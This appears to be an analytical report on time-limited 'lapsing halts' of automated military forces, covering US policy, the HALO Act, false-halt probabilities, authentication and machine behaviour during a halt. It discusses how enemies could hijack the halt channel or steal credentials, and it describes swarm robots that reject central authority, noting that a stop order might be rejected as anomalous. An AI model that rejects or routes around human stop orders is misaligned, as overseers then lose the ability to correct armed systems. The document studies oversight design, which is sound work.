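# Time-limited halts of automated military forces that lapse unless higher authority confirms them

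## What a lapsing halt is and what current rules say about stopping automated forces

A lapsing halt is a temporary stop on an automated military force that ends by itself unless higher authority decides to keep it. An automated force here is one whose units can select actions, including the use of weapons, without a human order for each one. Any one of a fixed group of officials may order the halt, and the machines pause at once. If a senior officer, a civilian leader or a collective body confirms the halt within a set time, it continues; otherwise, the force resumes operations.

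Few sources discuss the complete rule directly, and no public military system or statute is known to use all of it. Its parts exist separately in weapons policy, nuclear launch control, aircraft carrier deck operations, emergency law and software with expiring pauses. Claims about what a weapon must be able to do can therefore rest on military rules in force, but claims about how a lapsing halt would work in practice rest on comparison with other fields or on reasoning alone.

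### The steps of the rule

To start a lapsing halt, an authorized official (the halt-holder) sends an order. The machines check that the order is genuine, then stop doing whatever the rule covers. The rule might cover only new attacks, or movement too. Somebody has to settle this in advance, because a drone cannot simply stop in mid-air.

The same order opens the window, the fixed time between the start of the halt and its automatic end. It also notifies the ratifier, the person or body with the power to extend the halt. A useful notice would give the halt-holder's name, the time of the halt and the reason for it, because the ratifier has to judge a situation that someone else saw.

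Higher authority can then ratify the halt by confirming it before the window closes. Acknowledging the notice does not count as ratification. A superior can also cancel the halt early by ordering it to end. If neither happens before the window closes, the halt lapses.

The halt is unusual because it lapses, and the weapons resume operating, if the ratifier does not confirm it. The ratifier may have read the notice and disagreed with it, or may be asleep, dead or cut off by jamming. The force resumes in all these cases, which is why automatic resumption is the most disputed part of the rule.

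A superior who is watching and disagrees can cancel the halt within seconds, so the halt-holder has very little power when the superior is attentive. The halt-holder can still impose a pause when the superior is absent or undecided.

### The problem it answers, and two simpler rules

A force can usually recover from a ten-minute delay, but it cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong ship. This is a reason to make stopping easy and to give many people the power to do it, since the first person to notice an error may be far down the chain of command.

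A stop can also have irreversible effects. If the paused machines are air defenses and an attack comes during the pause, the resulting deaths are as final as those from a wrong launch. An enemy who knows about the rule also has a reason to provoke halts, by deceiving someone who can order one or by stealing that person's credentials. These dangers are reasons to limit what any one person can stop, or for how long. A lapsing halt is a compromise between these risks and the risk of a wrong launch, since it is easy to start but ends unless higher authority confirms it.

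A military could use one of two simpler rules. The first lets only the commander halt the force. This keeps authority in one place, but an officer who sees something going wrong has to reach and persuade the commander while the machines keep operating. The second lets any halt-holder call a persistent halt, which stays in force until someone with authority lifts it. This removes the delay, but it lets one mistaken or disloyal official idle the whole force. A superior may also hesitate to lift such a halt, because whoever restarts the machines will answer for what they do next.

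In an invented example, a force of 5,000 armed drones and vehicles has 200 halt-holders and a ratifier who takes two hours on average to decide. If only the commander may halt this force, and the commander is as slow as the ratifier, the machines keep operating for two hours on average after someone reports a fault. If a halt-holder may also halt them, the decision takes just as long, but the machines can be stopped in the meantime.

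But two hours is only an average. Suppose the window is three hours, a figure chosen for illustration, and one day the answer takes five. The result depends on whether the halt was justified or false. A halt is justified if a fully informed reviewer would have wanted it, and false if not.

| Rule | Stop was needed: hours the machines operate before the decision | Stop was not needed: hours the force is idle |
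|---|---|---|
| Only the commander may halt | 5 | 0 |
| Any halt-holder may call a persistent halt | 0 | 5 |
| Lapsing halt with a three-hour window | 2 | 3 |

The table assumes that the superior eventually makes the right decision, that every halt covers all 5,000 machines and that nobody calls another halt when the first one lapses. More generally, if the superior takes *D* hours to decide and the window is *W* hours, a false halt lasts for the shorter of the two. A justified halt protects for the first *W* hours. If *D* is longer than *W*, the machines then operate without review for *D* − *W* hours.

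A lapsing halt and a persistent halt give different results only when the ratifier fails to answer inside the window. If the ratifier is dead, the five hours in the persistent row become open-ended, and 5,000 machines sit idle until somebody finds another person with the authority to restart them. The case for the lapse depends on how often the ratifier fails to answer in time and on whether an idle force or an unchecked one is worse when that happens, and no military data settle either point.

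### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators pick the targets.

Under the directive, a weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The Department of Defense's 2012 version included only the time limit, and Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the geographic limit was new. Scharre also noted that the newer wording is softer. The department previously had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this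 way, and now it needs "sufficient confidence" that they will.

In this kind of stop, the machine checks its own conduct against limits set beforehand and halts itself if it breaks one. This would catch a drone that strays out of its area, but not one that stays within every limit while working through a wrong target list. A human halt is useful for that second kind of error.

The directive calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. It also repeats the department's "governable" ethical principle for AI, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. The directive defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to that class.

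A lapsing halt would need this kind of off switch, which has a basis in actual military policy. But the directive does not set a time limit for a halt or assign anyone to confirm it. It defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so the power to deactivate a system belongs to the people running it. The 200 officials in the invented force would have much more power, because they could stop machines that other people operate.

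The rules on starting are far more detailed. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again from a similar group of three before fielding. The rules have no comparable list of people who may stop the weapon once it is in the field.

The Department of Defense directive also gives some support to those who worry about stopping weapons too often. Its definition of failure says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". The directive also exempts certain supervised defenses from senior review, including weapons that protect crewed platforms and installations against time-critical or saturation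 attacks.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. This is a reason to want off switches demonstrated, not just required, though it doesn't show that any fielded weapon lacks one.

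### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Secretary of War, the administration's current title for the defense secretary, had 90 days to issue it, until September 3. The department must then review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

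It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the new text as not yet written. As of early December 2026, there is no known news report that the Pentagon has issued it. This is weak evidence that the update is unfinished, since the Pentagon could have completed it without publicity. The 2023 text remains the latest version known to be public.

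The memorandum gives some idea of how a lapsing halt would fit a revised directive. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, and a halt is plainly a corrective action. The revised directive is also supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, the designated succession of people through whom authority runs. This requirement is harder to reconcile with giving the halting power to someone outside that succession, such as a military lawyer or a safety inspector. Commanders could probably solve this by delegating the power themselves, and allowing a superior to cancel a halt early would leave the final decision with the superior.

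The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. On a natural reading, this bars contractors from holding the power to halt such a system, even though a manufacturer's engineers might be the first to spot a software fault.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed worry about the pace of the rewrite in a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He listed the ability to terminate among the things the existing directive secures, and warned that cutting safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised the possibility that foreign adversaries would manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents. If an enemy has corrupted software shared by thousands of machines, a lapsing halt that stops them all quickly is very valuable, but the same enemy might prefer to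 attack the halting channel instead of the weapons.

### The HALO Act and the defense bill

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697), as introduced, goes further than the directive does on stopping weapons. It would require clear procedures for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on June 8, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services.

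Like the directive, the bill would require each weapon to complete an engagement within a set time and area, and it would also limit the engagement to a designated set of targets. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits would have to end the engagement. Preparation for the engagement could not restart until the weapon's operator and commander had assessed what was deficient and recommended changes.

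This provision works the opposite way from a lapsing halt, because the weapon stays stopped indefinitely unless someone evaluates the engagement. If the evaluators in the invented force were as slow as its ratifier, a drone stopped under this provision would wait two hours on average and five on the bad day. The provision covers only a single engagement by a single system, whereas a lapsing halt can cover a whole force. The two could coexist if engagements still awaiting evaluation stayed switched off when a force-wide halt ended.

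Under a further safeguard in the bill, an unmanned weapon whose communications link fails or degrades could engage on its own only those targets an authorized operator had already selected. This restriction has no time limit either and lasts until the link is restored. If jamming blocks the ratifier's answer and also cuts off the drones, the halt can lapse, but the drones still couldn't choose new targets.

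The U.S. Senate bill does not specify how long a halt lasts or who would confirm one. It gives ultimate control over each weapon's use of force to a "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over that weapon. A junior official's halt would be hard to reconcile with that control unless the commander could cancel it. The bill's whistleblower section covers reports to oversight officials but not orders to machines.

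The bill also has a large exemption, which addresses the worry that a halt could leave a force disarmed under attack. The design and termination requirements do not apply to systems used exclusively against incoming rockets, shells, missiles and the like, provided that the time between detecting and intercepting a threat is too short for a human to authorize each engagement, and that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The exemption lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item. The drafters may have meant defenses against drones, but the words can also be read as exempting drones themselves under the same conditions, which would matter a good deal for a force made largely of them.

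The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to review all weapons already in service and immediately stop using any that the Secretary could not attest to be compliant. That amounts to a persistent halt on a whole class of weapons, under a rule that Congress writes and the Secretary applies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee covered some of the same issues in its draft of the annual defense policy bill, finished on June 10. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require human supervision, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. This language came mostly from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, not from Schiff's. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage of the Senate language uncertain.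 The requirements Liang lists would again ensure a way to stop a weapon without specifying how long a stop lasts.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

An American force like the invented one may soon have its own headquarters. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as the rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services, for which it would have "service-like authorities". A team named Project Agincourt is preparing for the command. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous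 Warfare Command*).

As of early December, the command is still being planned. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo, dated November 30 and written by the project's two leaders, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The leaders intend to discuss the command's authorities with Congress by December 31 and to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. Initial operational capability is due by October 1, 2027. Congress must authorize a new combatant command by statute, though the leaders wrote that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

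It is still unclear whether this headquarters would direct machines in combat or mainly supply them, which matters for a lapsing halt. Liang reported that the Senate committee's draft also contains a robotics command, which would employ its forces through other combatant commands. Under such an arrangement, the general who trained and equipped the drones and the general fighting with them could each claim the authority to confirm a halt. The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining unmanned forces at scale and delivering "persistent combat power". None of the milestones Vincent reports deals with who may stop those forces.

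## Who may call a halt, and how many false halts to expect

Giving more people the power to halt an automated force makes it more likely that someone will stop it when it has gone wrong, but also that someone will stop it needlessly. Both likelihoods depend on how many people hold the power, how often each of them errs, and whether one person's order is enough to halt the force.

### One-person and two-person halts

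Suppose each of *n* halt-holders has a probability *p* of calling a false halt in a given month, and one holder's mistake has no bearing on another's. The chance that a particular holder makes no mistake is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* of them avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false halt is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The invented force has 200 halt-holders. If each holder's monthly chance of calling a false halt, *p*, is 0.001, each calls one about every 83 years. Even at that low rate, the chance of at least one false halt in a month is about 18%, and the force can expect 2.4 a year. If *p* is 0.01, or one false halt per holder about every eight years, the monthly chance rises to about 87%. No known public source gives a real value of *p* for a military halt, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions.

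Now suppose that five of the 200 see a real problem, such as drones working from an outdated target list, and that each would act on it with probability 0.3. The figure is low to allow for doubt, distraction and fear of a superior's reaction. If one order is enough, the chance that the force stops is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If two holders must agree, the chance drops to 47%, because there is a 36% chance that exactly one of the five acts.

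In return, the two-person rule greatly reduces false halts. The chance that two or more of the 200 err in the same month is about 1.7%, which is an upper limit on the chance of a false halt because two mistaken calls weeks apart would not count as agreement. If the calls had to fall within three hours of each other, the chance would be about 1 in 6,000 a month.

| Orders needed from the 200 holders | Monthly chance of a false halt | Chance of a halt when five holders see a real problem |
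|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 83% |
| Two | At most 1.7% | 47% |
| Three | At most 0.1% | 16% |

The choice between the first two rows depends on how often real problems occur and how much more harm a missed halt does than a false one. If a real problem arises once a year, moving from one-person to two-person authority avoids a little over two false halts a year but misses about one more justified halt every three years. One-person authority is then the better rule if missing a justified halt does more than six or seven times the harm of a false halt. That seems likely for a force that might be firing on the wrong people, but much less likely for air defenses under attack.

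On the same assumptions, one-person authority produces about 0.8 justified halts and 2.4 false ones a year, so roughly three in four notices sent to the ratifier concern a false halt. A ratifier who learns this from experience may stop reading the notices closely, and a halt will lapse if nobody reads its notice.

### The unilateralist's curse

This is a case of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each member of a group can take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the action's value with some random, unbiased error. The action goes ahead if anyone's estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 50% chance that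 someone in a group of four will act.

The same model covers people who can each block an action, as halt-holders can. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder when the action can be undone, although undoing it uses resources and the harm may come before anyone notices. A lapsing halt ends on its own, so the curse should be mild unless an attack arrives during the pause.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence as the group grows. In a worked example, a person with sole power should act on any estimate above zero, but two people who share the power should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four people for one above 1. A simpler remedy is for each person to act only if they think most of the others who could act would vote for it. Training could teach halt-holders to make this check.

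But this advice could do harm in a dispersed force. In the model, everyone judges the same question on similar evidence, so the others' inaction is a reason for doubt. In the invented example, only five of the 200 holders can see the fault. The other 195 are silent because they know nothing about it, and a witness would be wrong to take their silence as disagreement. The higher bar makes sense only where many holders are watching the same events.

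Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Many people who acted against the majority turned out to be right, and a rule of deferring to one's peers would probably have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that where other pressures already hold people back, the curse might bring the amount of independent action closer to the right level. This may well apply to armed forces, which train people to defer to rank. If it does, the 0.3 chance that a witness acts is a greater concern than the 0.001 chance of a false halt.

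*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly describe the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents, however well they reason. Bostrom and colleagues agree that a rational person can correct for it without consulting anyone, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation. An officer with a minute to decide almost certainly cannot, so any correction has to be built into the rule or the training beforehand.

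### How many approvals to require

Economists have studied the same choice in organizations. In Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, a group accepts or rejects projects, and its members sometimes reject good ones and approve bad ones. A "polyarchy" accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. A hierarchy accepts it only if every level does. A committee of *n* members accepts it if at least *k* approve. If each member approves with probability *p*, the committee accepts with a probability equal to the sum, over every *j* from *k* to *n*, of:

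C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* of *n* members. When *k* is 1, the sum equals the false-halt formula above. If the "project" is a halt, one-person authority is a polyarchy. The rows of the table are then committees with *k* set to 1, 2 and 3.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best *k* rises with the size of the group, but by less than the number of members added. A military that added 100 halt-holders might therefore need to require more signatures, but far fewer than 100 more. The result applies only loosely to halts, because every member of their committee examines every project, whereas most halt-holders would never see the fault in question.

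The best *k* also depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz measure these with the ratio (1 − *α*)*z*₂ / *αz*₁, where *α* is the share of projects that are good, *z*₁ is the gain from accepting a good one and *z*₂ is the loss from accepting a bad one. The higher the ratio, the more approvals the group should require. For halts, *z*₂ is the harm from a false halt, so anything that makes false halts less harmful is a reason to require fewer approvals.

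Their main analysis leaves out delay, but they point out that delay does the most harm where approvals come one after another. This is a serious problem for a halt because the drones keep firing while the first holder looks for a second. The analysis also treats each member's error rate as fixed, but a holder who knows that somebody else must agree may call halts more freely, which would remove some of the protection the second signature gives.

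A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient. An automated force could mix the two by letting any single holder stop the machines in one area but requiring two holders to stop all 5,000. No military is known to have tried this for automated weapons, so the argument for it is only theoretical.

### When the mistakes have a common cause

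All these figures assume that holders err independently, and in a networked force they often won't. On October 23, 2010, five launch control centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had their communications with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles disrupted. The disruption lasted nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that early evidence pointed to the failure of a mechanical part, which put the centers' electronic status checks out of step until they blocked one another. If the crews in those five centers had been halt-holders, their superior could have received five alarming reports at once, all with the same cause.

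Mistakes with a common cause can raise the chance of a false halt more under the two-person rule than under the one-person rule. If each of the 200 holders errs with probability 0.001 a month, the monthly chance under the one-person rule cannot exceed 20% (200 times 0.001), however their mistakes are correlated. Under the two-person rule, it can rise from 1.7% to as much as 10%, which would happen if mistakes always came in pairs.

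More witnesses also help less when they rely on the same information. If the five officials who see the real problem all read the same screen, and either all believe it or all dismiss it, the chance of a halt falls from 83% to 30%, the same as for one official.

A rumor can cause a false halt without any technical fault. One officer hears that drones have hit a friendly unit and tells a second officer, and both call a halt, each taking the other's alarm as confirmation. A two-person rule protects much better against this if the second person has to check the evidence through a different channel.

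Stolen credentials are worse, because the thief wants the false halt and can choose when to call it. Requiring two credentials helps only if the thief cannot get both from the same place. Borja (2020) quotes a report that found poor password management and unencrypted communications in weapon systems. The researchers confirmed that their study included nuclear weapons.

### What the time limit changes

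A time limit restricts how long each false halt can last but does not make false halts less frequent. With a three-hour window, the invented force's 2.4 false halts a year idle it for at most about seven hours in total, whereas with persistent halts the total has no upper limit.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the time limit lowers *z*₂, the harm from a false halt, which favors requiring fewer signatures and letting more people call a halt. It also lowers *z*₁, the benefit of a justified halt, because a justified halt also ends after three hours if nobody confirms it. The limit strengthens the case for wide authority only if it reduces *z*₂ by a larger proportion than *z*₁. That is plausible for a fault that somebody can fix quickly, such as a wrong target list, but doubtful for corrupted software that takes a week to find.

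The time limit might make false halts more frequent, because people may call a halt more freely when they know it will soon lapse. This greater willingness would be partly welcome, since witnesses would also be more likely to call a halt when there is a real problem.

The seven-hour figure is also a poor guide to sabotage. Honest mistakes happen at random times, mostly when little is going on, but an enemy would call a halt just before attacking, and three hours might be all the attack needed. The ceiling also disappears if holders can call another halt whenever one lapses.

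### Wide lists and narrow lists

American forces already let very junior people stop dangerous activity in training. West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief* tells shooters that anyone who sees an unsafe act can call a cease-fire. Under a U.S. Navy flight training text, any member of a formation can end a maneuver. Kadena Air Base's *Don't be afraid to knock it off* says that any crew member on a larger aircraft can call "time out" if they see a hazard or feel that the aircraft commander has not considered their opinion in an emergency. Sailors on a carrier's flight deck have a similar power.

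In an example from the Air Force Safety Center's *Knock it off, knock it off*, an airman on the ground spots fuel leaking from an engine during startup and stops the procedure. An automated force spread over hundreds of miles would have many people in a position to notice problems like this, and a short list of people allowed to call a halt would exclude most of them.

All these examples come from settings where a needless stop does little harm and no enemy is trying to cause one. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, forbids anyone practicing radio deception from using the words "knock-it-off", but a real enemy would not follow that rule. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) is binding on training ranges but only advisory for units in combat.

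The military examples favor tighter control over who may call a halt when the weapons are live and the enemy is real. The U.S. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear missiles during the Cold War, refused to fit operational missiles with the remote destruct mechanism that test missiles usually carried. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who explains that the command feared the Soviets would find a way to set off all the mechanisms in flight. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) argued that designers could secure such a system against an enemy. An enemy who hijacked a lapsing halt would gain much less than one who destroyed missiles in flight, since the drones would still exist when the halt ended. But each extra credential for calling a halt gives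 the enemy another one to steal.

Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that a launch in today's Minuteman force takes votes from two separate crews, and that several launch control centers together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The Air Force requires software safeguards in nuclear systems that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to a letter published by the Arms Control Association.

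These cases fit a rule that lets many people order small halts but only a few order large ones. A mistaken halt of ten drones resembles a cease-fire on a shooting range, so many people could safely have that power, but a halt of all 5,000 machines could lose a battle.

### Choosing the halt-holders

Who is on the list can matter more than how long it is. Suppose the military cuts the 200 holders to 20. The monthly chance of a false halt falls to about 2%, close to the two-person figure. Now suppose five of the original 200 see a real problem. If the military picked the 20 at random, most of those five will have lost the power to halt the force, and the chance of stopping it falls from 83% to about 14%. If all five are still on the list, the chance stays at 83%. A well-chosen short list works better than the two-person rule, provided someone can predict who will see the problem.

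Duty officers who monitor the machines are the obvious first choice to call a halt, because they are on watch around the clock and know what normal behavior looks like. But officers in one operations center share the same displays and commander, so adding more of them provides fewer independent judgments than the formula assumes.

Legal advisers see other kinds of error. Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* describes advisers at the air operations center in Qatar who have had extensive access to classified material and have taken part in targeting from planning to the assessment after a strike. But American military lawyers have no veto over targets, according to Hvylya's *The ultimate lawyer is the commander*, which cites The Economist. Letting them call a halt would give them a new power, though only for three hours.

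Coalition air forces have something closer to a legal veto. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes the "red card holder" teams that countries send to American-led air campaigns. A country's team must approve a strike before that country's jet can carry it out. According to Utrecht University's summary of this research, the teams ask whether they may strike a target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the weapons available. They apply the legal tests of distinction (separating fighters from civilians), proportionality (weighing civilian harm against military gain) and necessity. Each team controls only its own country's aircraft, and a halt-holder's power could have similar limits.

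Civilian officials might know things that nobody in the operations center does, for example that diplomats have just agreed to a truce. They would also make mistakes for different reasons than the duty officers would. But they would rarely be watching the machines, and some might use a halt to reopen a policy argument they had lost.

A military also has to decide which grounds justify a halt. In June 2026, General Dan Caine, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished advice on "can we do this?" from advice on "should we do this?" Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) reports that Caine considers only the first appropriate for military leaders. On that view, an officer could halt the force because a target list is out of date or a strike would be illegal, but not because the campaign is unwise. The line is hard to draw in practice, since an officer who thinks a campaign unwise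 can usually find a fault in its data to cite instead.

University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) lists two to three months of initial training for nuclear missile crews, followed by another one to two months at the crew's own base. Training 200 people to call halts to that standard would take 50 to 83 years of working time in total, which is a practical reason to keep the list short. Wiese describes a screening program that looks both for people who might launch without orders and for people who might refuse a valid order. Screening officials who may call a halt would likewise have to identify both those who might call one without good reason and those who would never dare to call one.

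### Authenticating the order and stating its grounds

Only the president can authorize a Minuteman launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Any of 200 people could order a halt, so the machines would have to check that each order came from someone currently on the list and was not a recording of an old one. Wiese notes that the Minuteman complex is mostly cut off from outside computers. Drones that take halt orders by radio cannot be isolated in this way.

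The check must also be fast, and people under time pressure tend to weaken slow checks. Blair (2015) claimed that until 1977, crews had to set the panel that unlocked Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes, a code they all knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Even if the Air Force is right, halt-holders would have the same motive to pick an easy code, because the weapons keep firing during authentication. A device carried by the holder, together with a short personal code, might be a reasonable compromise.

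Existing stop calls suggest what a halt order should contain. In the U.S. Air Force manual, "knock-it-off" ends a whole exercise, and every aircraft acknowledges it in turn. "Terminate" stops one part of a larger exercise, and a pilot who makes the call by radio must say where. The Navy text prescribes fixed wording for both. A halt order would need to specify which machines it covers, so that someone authorized to call a halt who is worried about one area does not stop the entire force by accident.

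The force can act on a halt order that gives only the holder's name, the time and the machines affected. The reason can follow a few minutes later, since the machines can stop without it. The Army and Marine Corps regulation is a partial precedent. Under it, a range manager may suspend a person or unit from the ranges only with written authority from the senior commander, and the unit's commander must receive a written justification. In justifying a halt, the holder should also state whether they saw the problem directly or heard of it from someone else. If two halts arrive within minutes of each other, the ratifier can then check whether both came from the same rumor.

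## What the machines do during a halt

A halt order takes effect on each machine only when that machine receives it. In a force of 5,000, some machines will receive the order within a second, others will receive it late, and a few may never receive it. A machine's behavior when the halt ends depends on how its designers built the expiry. The two obvious designs fail in opposite ways when the radio link goes down.

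### From the order to the weapon

The halt-holder's device digitally signs the order to prove who sent it, and a transmitter broadcasts it. Each machine that receives the order checks that the signature is valid and that the order covers that machine, then changes state and sends back an acknowledgement.

In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) tested parts of this chain in a command system for unmanned army vehicles. A commander signs a permission for each link between a control station and a vehicle, stating what the station may do and when the permission expires. To withdraw a permission, the commander broadcasts a signed list of revoked permissions. Every node that receives a newer list stores it, closes the affected links and rebroadcasts the list, so a vehicle beyond the commander's range may still get it from another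 node.

Closing the communications link is enough to end an operator's control of a remote vehicle, but an automated weapon can keep attacking without that link. A halt order therefore has to change what the weapon itself is allowed to do.

The tests used four computers, one of them standing in for a vehicle. Withdrawing control from one station and giving it to another took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi. It took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds when the commander's link ran over a tactical radio, not counting the operator's time. The radio carried only 3.8 to 5 kilobits a second.

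At 4 kilobits a second, a 200-byte halt order would take 0.4 seconds to send. One broadcast could reach every machine in range, but addressing 5,000 machines one at a time would take 33 minutes. If each machine then returned a 50-byte acknowledgement over the same channel, the replies would take more than eight minutes. A real force would have more channels, but the command post would still not know which machines had stopped until well after the order went out.

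A halt order can still be worth obeying when it arrives 20 minutes late. The system that Rebolo and colleagues built discards ordinary messages whose timestamps fall outside a 400-millisecond window, to keep out recordings of old messages. That check would reject the late order. The revocation lists carry their own validity period, and a halt order could too. A machine would then accept each numbered order once, at any time before that period ended.

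The machine itself adds a further delay. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) describes a controller for excavators that repeatedly checks whether the machine still has authority to move. If the check runs every *Δ* seconds, the controller detects a loss of authority at most *Δ* seconds after the system records it, and preparing the response takes a little longer. For a weapon, the time from order to stop is the message delay, plus up to *Δ* seconds, plus the time to prepare and carry out a safe response.

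Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in a June 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the check on authority should be outside the AI model, at the point of action, and preferably in hardware that the model does not control. An enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs would then find it harder to bypass a restriction. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) covers robots that detect anomalous commands, reject central authority and fall back on agreement among themselves. This is a sensible defense against a hijacked command channel, but an order to stop in the middle of an attack might also look anomalous, which is another reason to put the check for halts outside the model.

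The acknowledgement of a halt order should come from the part of the machine that controls the weapon, because an acknowledgement from the radio proves only that the radio works. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two accidents with U.S. Navy drone boats stemmed partly from communication breakdowns between onboard systems and separate autonomy software. A halt order could also get lost between the two.

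### What "stop" means for different machines

A parked ground vehicle is the easy case because it can lock its weapon and wait three hours, provided it isn't blocking a road or in view of the enemy.

A loitering drone burns fuel during a halt. If it has 90 minutes of fuel left when a three-hour halt begins and its base is 30 minutes away, it has to turn for home within an hour. When the halt lapses, the drone may still need to refuel and fly back, so it can be out of action for longer than the halt itself.

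Hundreds of drones returning home together may also collide. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) deals with this by giving each drone its own return altitude, based on its ID number. A drone too damaged to return makes an emergency landing, which in a war could leave it in enemy hands.

A munition in flight may have no safe way to stop. Some designs might be able to turn away or dive into empty ground, while others accept no orders after launch. Similarly, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that canceling a permission may not cancel a job that a software system has already accepted, because the job may never check the permission again. A halt order therefore has to specify whether it covers munitions in flight, and the command post needs a list of those it cannot recall.

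Because "stop" has many meanings, a single stop command for all machines would be dangerous. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) separates the meanings into different commands. Its emergency commands to land or return take effect without confirmation, to avoid delaying recovery, but its command to cut the motors needs a second, confirming message. A halt-holder under pressure should not be able to drop a drone on a town by choosing the wrong command.

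In a second article for the Modern War Institute, in August 2026, Oktenli proposed that a weapon that loses permission to engage could still be allowed to navigate, sense, track a target, reposition, relay data or return to a designated area. Oktenli was writing about weapons that lose permission because jamming or decoys have degraded their information, but the list also suits a halt ordered by an official. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots. Ordinary actions fail if the authorization system is down, but a few emergency actions, such as stopping, moving to a marked safe position or asking for human help, may be approved in advance.

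Some of the actions Oktenli allows during a halt are easier to defend than others. Relaying data is useful because other machines may depend on the halted one for their orders. Tracking a target lets the drone attack as soon as the halt lapses, which helps if the halt was false but is harmful if it was ordered because of a problem with the target. Repositioning is the most doubtful, since a force could use a halt to move into better firing positions, and an enemy who had agreed to a truce would see the movement as an advance.

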